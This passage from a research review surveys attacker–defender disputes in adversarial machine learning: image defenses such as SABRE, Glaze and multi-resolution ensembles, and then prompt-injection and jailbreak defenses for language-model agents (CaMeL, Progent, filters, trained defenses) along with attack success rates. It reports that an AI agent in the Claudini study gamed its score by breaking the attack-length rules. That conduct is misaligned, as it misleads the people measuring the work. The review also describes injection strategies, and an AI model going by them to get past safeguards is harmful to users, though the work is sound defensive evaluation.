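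Nine months later, four of this version's designers, including Shumailov and Hanna Foerster, co-authored *Securing Computer-Use Agents Against Branch Steering Attacks* (Zingrillo, Foerster and colleagues, 2026). It found that branch steering worked against the adapted CaMeL in 87.8 percent of 74 test cases. The rate was 90.5 percent for an ordinary agent, so the adapted CaMeL gave almost no protection against this attack. Zingrillo and colleagues had left out CaMeL's security policies, as Foerster and colleagues had earlier, because a click has no fixed meaning for a policy to check.

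Shumailov also studied groups of agents with Peters-Gill and colleagues. In their example, one agent reads a database, a second coordinates the work and a third sends messages. All three run CaMeL. An attacker hides a command in the database, and the first two agents correctly treat it as data. But the coordinator includes the text in its instructions to the third agent. The third agent's privileged model treats the text as a request from its user and emails private information to the attacker.

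Peters-Gill and colleagues proved that, under mild assumptions, any such hierarchy of agents with a source of untrusted data has this gap. The gap was less common in practice. In their tests, attacks succeeded 12.9 percent of the time without CaMeL and 0.2 percent of the time with CaMeL on each agent.

Both teams also proposed a fix and reported that it reduced successful attacks to zero on their main test. Zingrillo and colleagues limit what the agent may do in each branch, while Peters-Gill and colleagues send instructions and data between agents separately. CaMeL's designers have been unusually open about its limits, but each team still measured its own new defense on tests it had built or adapted.

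### Author roles and contributions

The table lists the joint papers discussed above. Nasr and colleagues give by far the most detailed account of who did what. For several others, the published record gives the authors' backgrounds but not their individual contributions.

| Paper | Authors who had broken defenses | Authors who had worked on defenses | Were owners of the tested defense authors? | What each side contributed |
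|---|---|---|---|---|
| Carlini and colleagues, 2019 guidelines | Carlini, Athalye, Brendel | Papernot, Goodfellow, Kurakin, Mądry, Tsipras | No defense tested | Carlini and Athalye contributed most to the text, then Papernot |
| Carlini and Farid, fake pictures | Carlini | Farid | No, but owners helped to run the detectors | Not stated |
| Carlini and colleagues, certified robustness | Carlini, Tramèr | Sun, Kolter | Yes | Carlini and Tramèr were joint first authors; Sun and Kolter had co-designed the earlier version |
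| Chen and colleagues, StruQ | Wagner | Chen, Piet, Sitawarin | Yes | Unclear |
| Debenedetti and colleagues, CaMeL | Carlini, Tramèr | Hayes, Shi, Shumailov | Yes | Unclear |
| Nasr and colleagues, twelve defenses | Carlini, Tramèr | Sitawarin, among others | One of StruQ's four owners; most others absent | Nasr, Carlini and Sitawarin each built an automated attack; Schulhoff and Ilie ran the human contest |
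| Foerster and colleagues, CaMeL for computer use | Tramèr | Papernot, Shumailov | Yes | Unclear |

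## What errors have the two sides found in each other's work?

Most defenders take no part in attacks on their own defenses, so they can check the attackers' work only once the tests are finished. Some have found serious mistakes. In December 2024, Stanislav Fort showed that a team including Carlini and Tramèr had allowed changes to its test images of up to twenty times the permitted size. The correction invalidated the team's most striking numbers but not its main conclusion.

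### Ensemble everything everywhere

*Ensemble everything everywhere* (Fort and Lakshminarayanan, August 2024) introduced the defense, which combines three ideas. The classifier receives each picture at several resolutions at once (32, 16, 8 and 4 pixels across for CIFAR pictures), with random noise, shifts and color changes in each copy. It also collects predictions from the network's inner layers, because an attack that changes the final answer from "dog" to "car" usually leaves most of those layers' predictions at "dog". A voting rule called CrossMax then combines the predictions while limiting the influence of any one layer.

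Suppose three layers score a picture of a cat. They give "cat" 4, 3 and 0, and "dog" 1, 1 and 50, because an attacker has fooled the third layer. The average is 2.3 for cat and 17.3 for dog, so averaging gives the wrong answer. CrossMax first subtracts each layer's highest score from all of that layer's scores, which leaves 0, 0 and −50 for cat and −3, −2 and 0 for dog. It then subtracts each class's highest remaining score from that class's scores, which changes nothing here because both are 0. It then takes a middle value for each class, such as the median. The median is 0 for cat and −2 for dog, so CrossMax correctly chooses cat.

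Fort and Lakshminarayanan reported that their classifier, without any adversarial training, kept about 72 percent accuracy on CIFAR-10 and 48 percent on CIFAR-100, a similar collection with a hundred classes, when tested with AutoAttack using changes of up to 8/255. The CIFAR-100 figure was about five points higher than the best existing model's. Attacks on ordinary classifiers usually add what looks like noise, but attacks on this one produced recognizable features of the target class. They proposed that a model with this property will also be robust.

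In November 2024, Zhang, Nikolić and colleagues reported in *Gradient Masking All-at-Once* that this model was not robust. They trained the defense with its developers' public code and got similar results under AutoAttack. But the developers' evaluation passed the planted-weakness test that Zimmermann and colleagues had designed only 60 percent of the time, below the required 95 percent. The defense's randomness and CrossMax were causing gradient masking.

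The attackers got around CrossMax by replacing it with a plain average. They found adversarial examples for this simpler model, tried them on the real defense, and continued the search from there. The table shows the accuracy they first reported after each stage, and the final figures after they corrected their code.

| Attack | CIFAR-10 | CIFAR-100 |
|---|---|---|
| None | 88.9% | 64.1% |
| AutoAttack | 61.8% | 47.9% |
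| Ordinary gradient search, 500 steps | 54.0% | 34.6% |
| Adversarial examples from the simpler model | 32.6% | 22.2% |
| The same, averaging over the defense's randomness | 27.5% | 19.5% |
| Further search on the real defense | 19.8% | 12.5% |
| Repeated restarts | 3.5% | 0.3% |
| Corrected attack | 11% | 14% |

### How the changes added up

Fort wrote his own version of the attack, kept careful track of how much each picture changed, and could not get consistent results. He then read the code in the attackers' private repository and explained what he found in *A Note on Implementation Errors in Recent Adaptive Attacks Against Multi-Resolution Self-Ensembles* (Fort, 2025).

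The attack ran in rounds. Within each round, the code correctly kept every pixel value within 8/255 of where it had been when the round began. But each new round began from the previous round's altered picture, when the limit should always have applied to the original. If x₀ is the original and xₙ the picture after n rounds, the largest possible change is:

‖xₙ − x₀‖ ≤ ‖x₁ − x₀‖ + ‖x₂ − x₁‖ + … + ‖xₙ − xₙ₋₁‖ ≤ n × 8/255

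Each round allows a change of 8/255, so two rounds allow 16/255, three allow 24/255 and four allow 32/255. Fort measured changes of about 15.8/255, 23.6/255 and 30.5/255, so the attack used nearly all of the extra change allowed. The default setting was 20 rounds, which allows 160/255, or 63 percent of the full range. One of the pictures Fort published had changed by 83/255, which anyone could see.

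Jie Zhang, the attack paper's first author, confirmed the mistake by email on December 10, and Tramèr apologized publicly two days later. The corrected paper explains the bug and thanks Fort. It also describes a new safeguard, a separate script that checks the saved results, so that a mistake in the attack code can't also hide the evidence of it.

Like bugs that make a defense look stronger than it is, this one probably lasted because it produced the result the attackers who wrote it expected, a defense with almost no robustness. Two of them had helped design the planted-weakness test, which is meant to catch this kind of error in defenders' code.

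### What remained in dispute

The corrected attack still removed most of the robustness in the model it tested. The remaining 11 percent accuracy on CIFAR-10 is about what random guessing would achieve. The remaining 14 percent on CIFAR-100 suggests some real robustness, since guessing would achieve 1 percent. A second team's evaluation also supported the conclusion. Christian Schlarmann, working with Croce and Hein, had independently described a similar attack in a public comment on the defense, and Zhang and colleagues added results from that evaluation to their corrected paper.

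Fort replied that Zhang and colleagues had tested a weak version of the defense, based on a quick demonstration he had put online. They had used the official training code because the larger models and the code for training them were not public. Fort built a stronger version using all 54 layers of a large network and measured more than 20 percent accuracy on CIFAR-100 with the limit correctly applied. In 2018, the developers of adversarial logit pairing had made an objection similar to Fort's.

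Fort called his figure preliminary, and he got it by attacking his own defense, so a better attack might lower it. But even if it is right, it is less than half of the 48 percent in the original paper and less than half of what the best earlier model had achieved under AutoAttack.

Fort also questioned whether all the successful attacks should count. At a lecture in Lausanne in November 2024, he showed two pictures, each altered within the 8/255 limit, with a short list of possible labels. The alterations had changed the model's answer from "house" to "road" for one and from "sea" to "mountain" for the other. Most of the audience chose the same wrong labels. If a change alters what people see, the model's new answer is arguably not an error.

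This is a reasonable objection to the bound, but two chosen examples can't show how often this happens, and the short list of labels may have steered the audience. CIFAR pictures are also so small that some are hard to recognize even before an attack. If the problem were common, it would affect every model researchers test at 8/255, including the ones Fort and Lakshminarayanan compared theirs with. Someone could settle the matter by showing people a random sample of successful attacks next to the original pictures.

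### Four versions of SABRE

The exchange over SABRE went much worse. *Sabre* (Diallo and Patras, 2024) presented a defense that filters adversarial noise out of an image and then reconstructs the image. IEEE S&P accepted the paper for its 2024 conference. That spring, Carlini told Diallo and Patras that their test code contained a bug, and published his findings in May, two weeks before the conference.

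Carlini (2024), in *(yet another) Broken Adversarial Example Defense at IEEE S&P 2024*, pointed out that two results in Diallo and Patras's paper looked wrong even without the code. They reported more than 60 percent accuracy on MNIST when an attacker could change each pixel by half the full range. Changes that large can turn every picture solid grey, so no classifier could get more than about 10 percent. They also reported 83 percent accuracy on ordinary pictures and 94 percent on attacked ones. Diallo and Patras answered that the defense removes noise, which makes classification easier. Carlini replied that an "attack" that leaves every picture unchanged would then be stronger than the attacks in the paper.

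The bug was that the original test code applied BPDA, a method for getting past a step without a useful gradient, to a step that already had one. The approximation misdirected the attack. Carlini (2024), in *Cutting through buggy adversarial example defenses*, fixed the bug by changing one line, and accuracy fell to zero.

Diallo and Patras said their first code release had been incomplete and published a second version, which added a step that rounds pixel values. Rounding is the standard example of a step that does need BPDA, but the new test code left BPDA out. Carlini added it, again by changing one line, and accuracy fell below the baseline.

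They then told Carlini that the rounding needed a further adjustment for CIFAR-10. By his account, he emailed them six times in six weeks asking for the code or a description of the change, and asked the conference's program chairs to help. He still didn't get the information, so he published. The third version arrived three weeks later and changed about 300 lines. Carlini reduced its accuracy to zero by disabling one line during the attack. A fourth version followed, and another small change broke it too. He last revised his paper on July 1.

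Diallo and Patras seem not to have published a separate reply, but Carlini quotes their response in his paper. They said they left the rounding step out of the original paper because space was short and the step was not fundamental to the method. Carlini argued that this can't be right, because either the step is unnecessary and his first attack broke the defense, or it is necessary and the paper should have described it. He also reports that they made contradictory statements about the rounding and declined to verify his adversarial examples.

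The correspondence established that the original evaluation was wrong and that none of the four released versions of the defense withstood attack. Anyone with the code can repeat those tests, so these findings don't depend on trusting Carlini. It remained unclear which version had produced the figures in the paper, and whether the defense had included the rounding step from the beginning. Only Diallo and Patras could answer those questions. The program chairs might have insisted on an answer, but Carlini reports only that several exchanges with them produced no result.

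Carlini was also frustrated that hardly anyone else was checking published defenses. He had broken more than 30 by then, and he offered to buy dinner for the next person to break one from a leading security conference before he did.

### Replies from the thirteen teams

Most owners have responded more constructively than this. Tramèr and colleagues wrote to the thirteen teams in their 2020 study and offered to share their attack code or adversarial examples. Twelve teams acknowledged that the attacks worked, and the thirteenth did not reply to the first message.

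This is good evidence that the attackers had tested the right defenses, because they had the defenders' code in every case, and a team that received adversarial examples could run them on its own model without understanding the attack. It is weaker evidence for the exact figures, because the attackers wrote the only account of these replies, and a team could accept that an attack worked without checking how far accuracy fell. The study also made the result easier to accept by criticizing the evaluations and leaving open whether some of the underlying ideas might still be useful.

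### The dispute over Glaze

A University of Chicago group led by the computer scientist Ben Zhao made Glaze, a tool for artists. Someone can copy an artist's style by fine-tuning an image generator, or training it a little further, on that artist's pictures. Glaze makes small changes to a picture before the artist posts it, so that a generator trained on it learns the wrong style. Here the defender changes the image, and the attacker tries to undo the change.

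Shan, Wu and colleagues (2023), in *A Response to Glaze Purification via IMPRESS*, give the method as:

minimize over δ: ‖ E(x + δ) − E(Ω(x, T)) ‖, with the visible difference kept below p

Here x is the artwork, δ is the change made to it, and Ω(x, T) is the same artwork redrawn in a different style T. E is the part of the generator that converts a picture into an internal representation. The protected picture's representation is close to that of the redrawn one, but people see something close to the original.

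Shan and colleagues, of the Glaze team, responded to IMPRESS, an attack meant to remove Glaze's protection. The attackers had given them the code and discussed the work with them before it was published. The Glaze team found that IMPRESS had been tested mainly on famous painters such as Monet and Van Gogh, whose styles the image generator had already learned. When they tried it on the work of two living artists, the copies had obvious flaws. They also objected to the automatic measure of success, which checked only whether a copy belonged to the right genre, so even a very poor copy of a cubist painting could pass.

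The next attack addressed both criticisms. Hönig, Rando and colleagues (2024), in *Adversarial Perturbations Cannot Reliably Protect Artists From Generative AI*, used art by five historical and five contemporary artists. They had people compare a picture from a generator trained on protected art with one from a generator trained on unprotected art. If the protection made no difference, people would prefer the first picture half the time.

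Hönig and colleagues' best method, noisy upscaling, adds random noise to a protected picture and then enlarges it with an ordinary program trained to clean up noisy images. Judges preferred the resulting copies 42.2 percent of the time for historical artists and 43.5 percent for contemporary ones. The researchers concluded that the idea behind IMPRESS was sound after all.

Hönig and colleagues also found that Glaze worked less well than the Glaze team had reported, even when nobody tried to remove it. In the team's original study, copying succeeded 6 percent of the time with protection and failed 4 percent of the time without it. By those figures, a copy made from protected art should beat one made from unprotected art at most 10 percent of the time, because either the first copy must succeed or the second must fail. Hönig and colleagues measured 30 percent. The two studies asked judges different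 questions, which may account for some of the gap. After talking to the Glaze team and receiving its fine-tuning script, Hönig and colleagues identified a likely cause. They had used a standard script that differed slightly from the team's, and Glaze protected much less well against it.

The attackers sent their results to the defenders before publishing. The Glaze team thanked them and confirmed that noisy upscaling had a significant effect on version 1 and some effect on version 2.0. At first the team also argued that the attack badly damaged image quality, particularly for faces and textured art, but it based this on its own reimplementation of the attack. When the attackers shared their code, the team added an update saying that the original produced better images than the reimplementation. It also released version 2.1, with extra protection against this attack.

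By this point the two sides agreed on most of the facts but disagreed about whether artists should use Glaze despite its limitations. The Glaze website itself said that the tool was "not a permanent solution" and that a future method might expose art it had once protected.

Hönig and colleagues argued that an artist can't update a picture that other people have already downloaded. A forger can save protected pictures and train on them once an attack appears, so version 2.1 doesn't protect art posted with an earlier version. They also worried that an artist who trusts the tool may post work they would otherwise have kept offline.

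The Glaze team replied that virus scanners and spam filters are imperfect too, and people are still better off with them. In its view, artists understand that protection is a continuing struggle and will reapply the tool as it improves. Whether weak protection helps artists depends partly on what they believe and what they would do without Glaze. If they would post the same pictures anyway, they lose only some image quality by using it. If they post more because they feel safe, they could end up worse off. Neither side gave evidence on this.

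After Zhao criticized Carlini's motives on a public chat server, *Why I attack* (Carlini, 2024) defended publishing without waiting for a fix. Carlini had given OpenAI 90 days to repair a flaw in ChatGPT because the company could fix it for every user at once. He argued that nobody could do that for pictures already online, so every day of delay meant more artists posting art with protection that didn't work. Zhao's group had received a draft so that it could check for errors, not prepare a patch. Carlini's argument is strong for art that was already public but weaker for art that artists had not yet posted, because a patch could still protect that art against this particular attack.

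Later work supported the attackers' prediction of further attacks. The University of Cambridge's *AI art protection tools still leave creators at risk, researchers say* (2025) reports that a different group found serious weaknesses in Glaze and its sister tool Nightshade, which together had almost nine million downloads. TU Darmstadt's *Light in the darkness* identifies the attack as LightShed and quotes its developers as saying they want to work with others on better protection.

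### What it took to find each error

In most of these cases, finding the error required the other side's code but no special expertise in that side's method.

| Error | Who found it | What they needed |
|---|---|---|
| Impossible accuracy figures for SABRE | Outsider | The published paper |
| Misuse of BPDA in SABRE's tests | Outsider | Released code |
| Changes that grew with every round | Owner of the defense | The attackers' private code |
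| IMPRESS tests on mostly famous painters | Owners of the defense | The attackers' code and knowledge of the tool's users |
| Glaze's dependence on one training script | Outsiders | The owners' script and a conversation with them |
| A weak copy of noisy upscaling | Owners of the defense | The attackers' code |

The owners' knowledge mattered most in judging whether a test resembled real use. The Glaze team knew that its users were living artists and which script had produced its own results. An outsider might have guessed who the users were but could hardly have worked out which script the team had run.

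SABRE needed an outsider for a different reason. Its developers had the code all along, and the conference's reviewers had the impossible figures. Carlini had no more information than they did, but he had seen the same mistakes many times and had no stake in the defense. Fort was similarly placed to check the attack on his own work. He had a strong motive to doubt the result, and anyone with the saved images could have found the bug by checking the size of the changes.

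Sharing code did less to settle the disagreements that lasted. In two of them, the relevant material had never been released: Fort's larger model in one case, and whatever version of SABRE produced the published figures in the other. In a third, the attackers had to test the finished Windows program because Glaze's owners could not share the source code. The attackers still broke the protection. Code could not have resolved the remaining disagreement, which was about how artists behave.

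## Did defenses for language models repeat the pattern?

Defenses for language models have mostly repeated the pattern. In October 2025 Nasr and colleagues broke twelve such defenses, most of whose designers had reported attack success rates near zero. Defenses that limit what an AI agent can do have held up better than those that try to recognize malicious text, but the attacks on agent-limiting defenses have been weaker so far.

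The twelve defenses address two problems, jailbreaks and prompt injections. In a jailbreak, the user tries to make a model do something its developer wants it to refuse, such as explaining how to build a weapon. In a prompt injection, an attacker targets the user by hiding instructions in an email or web page, which may make the model leak private data or delete files.

### Twelve defenses in 2025

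Three of the defenses rely on extra wording in the prompt. Spotlighting marks which text the model should trust, prompt sandwiching repeats the user's request, and RPO adds a safety prompt optimized against known jailbreaks. Circuit Breakers, StruQ and MetaSecAlign train the model on examples of attacks. Protect AI, PromptGuard, PIGuard and Model Armor are filters, separate models that inspect text and block whatever looks malicious.

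The last two use a check that the attacker isn't supposed to know about. Data Sentinel asks a model to repeat a secret key and ignore the incoming text. If the model doesn't repeat the key, it has probably followed instructions in the text instead, so the defense rejects the text. MELON runs an agent twice, the second time with a harmless request in place of the user's. If the agent takes the same action both times, the user's request can't have been the reason, so MELON flags an injection.

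Nasr and colleagues attacked the defenses with a language model trained by trial and error, a search that kept rewriting earlier attempts, a gradient-based method, and more than 500 people in an online contest. For each defense, they chose the attack they thought most likely to work.

| Type of defense | Defense | Success rate of automated adaptive attack |
|---|---|---|
| Prompt wording | Spotlighting | over 95% |
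| Prompt wording | Prompt sandwiching | over 95% |
| Prompt wording | RPO | 98% |
| Training on attacks | Circuit Breakers | 100% |
| Training on attacks | StruQ | 100% |
| Training on attacks | MetaSecAlign | 96% |
| Filter | Protect AI, PromptGuard and Model Armor | over 90% each |
| Filter | PIGuard | 71% |
| Secret check | Data Sentinel | over 80% (accuracy on the attacker's task) |
| Secret check | MELON | 95% |

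The rows come from different tests, so they can't be used to rank the defenses. The contrast with static tests is clearest on AgentDojo, a benchmark of simulated tasks such as paying bills and sending messages. When Nasr and colleagues replayed the benchmark's standard injections, as few as 1 percent succeeded against Spotlighting and prompt sandwiching. MetaSecAlign's designers had reported a 2 percent attack success rate against their defense.

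Secrecy gave MELON little protection, since the attack succeeded 76 percent of the time without any information about the defense and 95 percent when the attacker knew its design and code. Many of the injections that got past filters looked like ordinary office messages, so a filter strict enough to catch them would also block many legitimate messages.

The trained models failed in much the same way as earlier image classifiers. Training on a fixed set of attacks had given image classifiers little lasting protection, while adversarial training, which keeps generating new attacks, gave them some. The training examples for the three trained defenses included some optimized attacks, but these did not prepare the models for an attacker who adapted afterwards.

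Contest participants produced 265 successful attacks on Spotlighting, 178 on prompt sandwiching and 69 on MELON. On a selected subset of scenarios and defenses, they collectively succeeded in every case, while the automated search succeeded in 69 percent. The comparison favors the humans, since only one of several hundred people had to succeed in each case. But a popular product also has many attackers, and they can share what works.

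Nasr and colleagues picked the twelve defenses to cover a range of techniques, so the result does not estimate how many defenses would fail overall. As in 2020, the attackers needed no fundamentally new methods, but the defenses' original evaluations were weaker than those of 2020. Many designers replayed old attacks or ran a standard algorithm unchanged, which is closer to how researchers tested the detectors of 2017.

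### Why are language models harder to test?

An attack on an image classifier has a clear goal, which is to produce a wrong label, and a clear limit, such as changing each pixel value by at most 8/255. Rando, Zhang and colleagues (2025) argue in *Adversarial ML Problems Are Getting Harder to Solve and to Evaluate* that attacks on language models usually have neither.

Attackers often try to make the model produce something harmful, and people disagree about what counts as harmful. Even when they agree that a topic is harmful, they may not be able to judge whether a particular answer is. For example, someone without training can't easily tell whether instructions for building a bomb would work.

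The attacker can also write anything at any length, spread an attack over a long conversation, or retrain the model if they have access to its parameters. Some of these attacks show very little. A user who supplies a harmful passage and asks the model to repeat it learns nothing new, but researchers have no agreed rule for excluding such cases. Without a limit on what the attacker can do, researchers can't use the kind of proof behind certified image defenses.

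Searching for attacks is harder too. An attacker can move a pixel value slightly in the direction of the gradient, but can't make a similarly small change to a word. This is one reason people were still better than algorithms at attacking language models in 2025, even though simple algorithms had long been better than people at fooling image classifiers.

Testers often use another language model to judge whether an attack worked, because reading thousands of replies takes too long. Rando and colleagues describe several problems with this. Some graders count any reply that isn't a refusal as a success for the attacker, even if the reply is useless. An attack can also fool the grader along with the model. And a defense may contain a filter that resembles the grader. If the filter and the grader were identical, the defense would block everything the grader would flag as harmful and get a perfect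 score, even if both missed many harmful replies.

Prompt injections are easier to grade when the attacker wants a specific action, such as sending money, because a program can check whether the agent did it. Nasr and colleagues checked each of their successful attacks by hand to make sure it had not merely exploited the scoring.

Testers must also check that a defended model is still useful, because a model that refuses every request is safe but useless. Companies often update their models without announcing it, so two teams that test the same product a month apart may be testing different systems.

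Some disagree that the problem has become harder. Rando and colleagues acknowledge the view that jailbreaks are conceptually simpler than adversarial examples, because the developer wants to prevent a behavior in every context, while an image classifier must still use every label correctly. Others argue that developers don't need perfect security and that a combination of imperfect safeguards may be enough.

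### Do several safeguards add up?

Whether a combination is enough depends on whether the safeguards fail on the same prompts. If two safeguards let through shares p₁ and p₂ of a set of harmful prompts, the share that gets past both is:

p₁p₂ + ρ × √( p₁(1 − p₁) × p₂(1 − p₂) )

Here ρ is the correlation between the two safeguards' failures. Suppose each safeguard lets through 20 percent of the prompts. If their failures are unrelated, ρ is zero and 4 percent of the prompts get past both. If ρ is 0.5, 12 percent do.

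Alotaibi and Ahmed (2026), in *How Diverse Are Layered Safeguards?*, put seven safeguards around a small, older language model. Without safeguards, their main attack succeeded on 74 percent of harmful requests. A classifier reduced this to 3 percent, another safeguard reduced it to 65 percent, and the other five had no clear effect. A second attack, in which a language model rewrote its own prompts, got past the classifier 19 percent of the time with a thirtieth of the search effort. Testing with only the first attack would have greatly overstated the classifier's strength.

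The requests that got past one safeguard also tended to get past the others. Much of this overlap arose because the model answered some requests more readily than others, whichever safeguard was in place. Alotaibi and Ahmed could not show that any two safeguards failed on usefully different requests. Their results do not directly measure ρ, because the attacker wrote new prompts for each safeguard. Newer models may also behave differently. But the overlap is a reason to attack the whole stack instead of multiplying the separate failure rates.

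### What happens when the attacker can try again?

A low failure rate also means less if an attacker can make many attempts. *Adaptive Evaluation of Out-of-Band Defenses Against Prompt Injection in LLM Agents* (Narisetty, Kore and colleagues, 2026) cites Anthropic's figures for prompt injections against Claude Opus 4.5 in coding environments. An adaptive attacker succeeded 4.7 percent of the time with one attempt, 33.6 percent with ten and 63.0 percent with a hundred. If every attempt had the same independent chance of success, at least one in a hundred would succeed more than 99 percent of the time. Some cases must therefore be much harder than others, but the success rate for one attempt is still a poor measure of the risk.

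*Adaptive Adversaries* (Jain, Hartmann and Li, 2026) had one language model attack another in 21 simulated tasks, such as protecting a password or judging a research paper. Each contest lasted up to 15 rounds. The attacker could see the replies to its earlier attempts, while the defender started each round with no memory of earlier rounds. Claude Opus 4.6, GPT-5.4 and Gemini 2.5 Pro each played both roles across 945 contests.

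In the first round, attacks never succeeded against Claude or GPT and succeeded 1.0 percent of the time against Gemini. Within 15 rounds they succeeded 7.9 percent of the time against Claude, 9.5 percent against GPT and 16.8 percent against Gemini, and the rates were still rising when the contests ended.

Part of this increase arose because Jain and colleagues had revised the benchmark's tasks so that attacks could succeed over several rounds. A separate experiment gives better evidence that adaptation itself matters. On three of the tasks, an attacker given 15 attempts won 13 of 36 contests when it could see its earlier attempts and the replies, and none when it had no record of them.

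In another experiment, memory of earlier rounds also helped the defender, reducing the attacker's success rate from 57.4 to 31.5 percent. A real attacker may be able to avoid this by opening a new session for each attempt.

The averages also hid the models' opposite weaknesses. In a larger follow-up, Claude revealed the password in 30 of 60 contests, while Gemini revealed it in 3. But forged reviewer scores misled Gemini in 26 of 60 contests and never misled Claude. Jain and colleagues then added a paragraph telling the models to trust the main task over later additions that contradicted it. This stopped the forgeries in all 45 new contests but did nothing to protect the password. A developer who tested the paragraph on only one of these tasks would misjudge how well it works.

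### Do limits on an agent's actions work better?

Jain and colleagues tested models without any outside protection. A different approach is to accept that an injection may fool the model and limit what the model can do afterwards. CaMeL, described earlier, and Progent both work this way. Each time an agent tries to use a tool, Progent checks the request against a list of permitted actions. The check is ordinary software, so an injection can't make it allow an action that isn't on the list. But a language model writes the list and can extend it during the task, after reading data that an attacker may control.

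Narisetty and colleagues targeted this weak point with an injection that presented the harmful action as a routine step the user had already approved, so that the language model would add it to the list. They tested it on AgentDojo with a small open model, Qwen2.5-7B, and repeated the whole study three times.

| Simulated application | No defense, standard attack | Progent, standard attack | Progent, adaptive attack |
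|---|---|---|---|
| Banking | 19.0% | 1.9% | 3.7% |
| Slack (workplace messaging) | 58.3% | 10.8% | 4.2% |
| Office workspace | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| Average | 25.8% | 4.2% | 2.6% |

Progent clearly stopped most of the standard attacks. The adaptive result is much weaker evidence, because an attacker who knows the defense should do at least as well as one who doesn't. Narisetty and colleagues suspect that the disguise also made the agent less likely to obey the injection. A real attacker could use whichever attack works better in each application, which would raise the average to at least 4.8 percent. The workspace results add nothing to the comparison because the attacks failed there even without a defense.

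Narisetty and colleagues also have a stake in the answer, because their company, LaunchSafe, builds security tools on the same principle. They call the result preliminary and say a stronger attack might succeed. Progent's designers had found similar success rates, about 0.5 to 4.2 percent, for their own adaptive attacks.

The ten-defense comparison by Ma and colleagues used a better attacker, although the attacker had no information about which defense was in place. On GPT-4o-mini, the attacker succeeded 52.4 percent of the time without a defense and 7.7 percent of the time against Progent. It succeeded 33.4 percent of the time against the filter DataFilter and 15.4 percent against another filter, ProtectAI, at least twice the rate of the fixed attacks.

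Ma and colleagues also found that a defense's success can depend on how fully the user's request specifies the task. Some requests state exactly what the agent should do, such as changing an address to a given street and number. Others leave the action to outside data, as when a user tells the agent to do everything on an online to-do list. An injection can then look like one more item on the list, which makes it hard for a filter to detect. PIGuard let through 17.3 percent of attacks on fully specified tasks and 54.2 percent on open-ended ones. Progent and two similar defenses, DRIFT and ROPE, let through at most 11 percent of attacks on every type of task.

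They achieve this partly by limiting the agent to reading data when the request doesn't say which actions it needs, which also stops the agent from completing legitimate items on the to-do list. In the tests by Narisetty and colleagues, Progent reduced the share of tasks the agent completed under attack from 45 to 27 percent and needed about 15 times as many language model calls. Ma and colleagues measured a loss of at most 7 percentage points for Progent when there was no attack. The difference may be because Narisetty and colleagues used a small model both as the agent and to write the permissions.

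Limits on actions also can't stop an injection that only changes what the agent tells the user, such as by making a summary misleading. With branch steering, the attack on the computer-use version of CaMeL, an attacker can sometimes do damage through actions the plan allows. The evidence so far favors these defenses over filters and special prompts, but nobody appears to have attacked several of them with the effort and inside knowledge that Nasr and colleagues used against the twelve defenses they tested.

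### Can AI agents do the attacking?

AI agents may make such tests easier to run. When Tramèr and colleagues wrote in 2020 that adaptive attacks could not be automated, the available tools were fixed packages such as AutoAttack. An agent can read a defense's code, try an attack and revise the attack.

*AutoAdvExBench* is the most direct test of the 2020 claim. Carlini and colleagues gave agents the code of 51 published image defenses and 24 simplified versions written as exercises. A defense counted as broken if an agent reduced the model's accuracy to less than half its original value. At ICML 2025, they reported that a group of agents together broke 87 percent of the exercises and 37 percent of the published defenses. In March of that year, the best single agent had broken 21 percent of the published defenses.

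Much of the difficulty lay in the code. The best agent in March could run only 31 of the 51 defenses in the form an attack needs, and it obtained gradients for 22. No agent broke any of the 16 defenses written for an outdated version of TensorFlow, a machine learning library. Giving the agents the relevant attack paper barely improved their results, which suggests that they gained little from remembering the attacks other researchers had already published on some of the 51. These scores are from 2025, and much stronger models have appeared since.

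The agents in *Claudini* instead had to invent better general-purpose white-box attack algorithms. Their best algorithm succeeded on 80 percent of harmful requests against a safety filter released by OpenAI, compared with 48 percent for the best of 33 existing algorithms. The agents mostly combined and tuned published ideas, and they did much worse without a library of earlier attacks. One agent also started gaming its score, for example by using longer attack texts than the rules allowed. Its score on the practice task improved, but its attacks worked no better on new requests.

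The most recent evidence comes from Google DeepMind. In *Scaling Adaptive Prompt Injection Attacks with Agent Swarms*, Kurakin, Karande and colleagues (2026) used 16 AI agents in teams of two to search for prompt injections. Each agent could try 20 injections per scenario, see how close each one came to succeeding, and read the other agents' notes and top results. Alexey Kurakin, who had earlier helped design a defense called adversarial logit pairing, was attacking his employer's models and three open ones.

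Each of the 100 scenarios had a harmless goal, such as getting a model to record someone's blood pressure while it booked a tutoring session. Kurakin and colleagues wanted to know whether a model would follow a stranger's instructions at all. If the goal were harmful, a model that would otherwise obey might refuse because it recognized the harm. The table shows how often the attack succeeded when Gemini 4 Argon, the strongest attacker, controlled the agents.

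| Model under attack | Within 150 attempts | Within 320 attempts |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 4 Argon | 13% | 34% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 66% | 90% |
| Gemini 3.7 Flash | 69% | 94% |
| Gemini 3.6 Flash | 97% | 99% |
| Kimi K3 | 95% | 99% |
| GLM-5.3 | 99% | 99% |
| DeepSeek-V4.1 Flash | 99% | 99% |

These figures overstate the danger to users of a finished product, because Kurakin and colleagues switched off the defenses that Google adds outside the Gemini models. In a smaller test on AgentDojo with those defenses on, a weaker version of the attack, limited to 25 attempts per scenario, succeeded in 6 of 80 scenarios against Gemini 3.6 Flash. An existing open-source attack succeeded in 2 of the 80.

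Kurakin and colleagues also suggest that human attackers may be succeeding less often. Injections that people found in a public contest, the GraySwan Arena, worked on many leading models but now succeed less than 1 percent of the time against recent Gemini models and some Claude models. However, this test is static, so it doesn't measure what the same people could do if they attacked the new models directly.

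The 2020 claim no longer holds in general, since agents now adapt attacks to particular models and defenses without an expert guiding each step. But their success depends heavily on which model is attacking. Six weaker models tried to attack Gemini 4 Argon in the same way, and none succeeded in more than about 3 percent of scenarios within 150 attempts. Three of them, all Gemini Flash models, never succeeded in the main comparison. A developer who had tested Gemini 4 Argon with only those three would have missed the weakness that the stronger attacker found.

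## Is a joint paper more reliable than separate papers, contests or bounties?

Joint papers are good at preventing misunderstandings about a defense, but they are weaker evidence that the defense works, because the authors choose each other and must all accept the conclusions. None of the studies described so far compares joint papers with separate ones, so the arguments rest on individual cases and on experience in other fields.

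### What co-authorship adds

The people who built a defense know how it is meant to work and which code produced the published figures. Attack researchers know how defenses usually fail and have less reason to hope that this one survives. If they work together, the attackers don't have to rebuild the defense, and each side can check the other's code before anyone publishes. Fort found the bug in the attack on his defense after the attackers had released their paper. As a co-author, he might have found it earlier.

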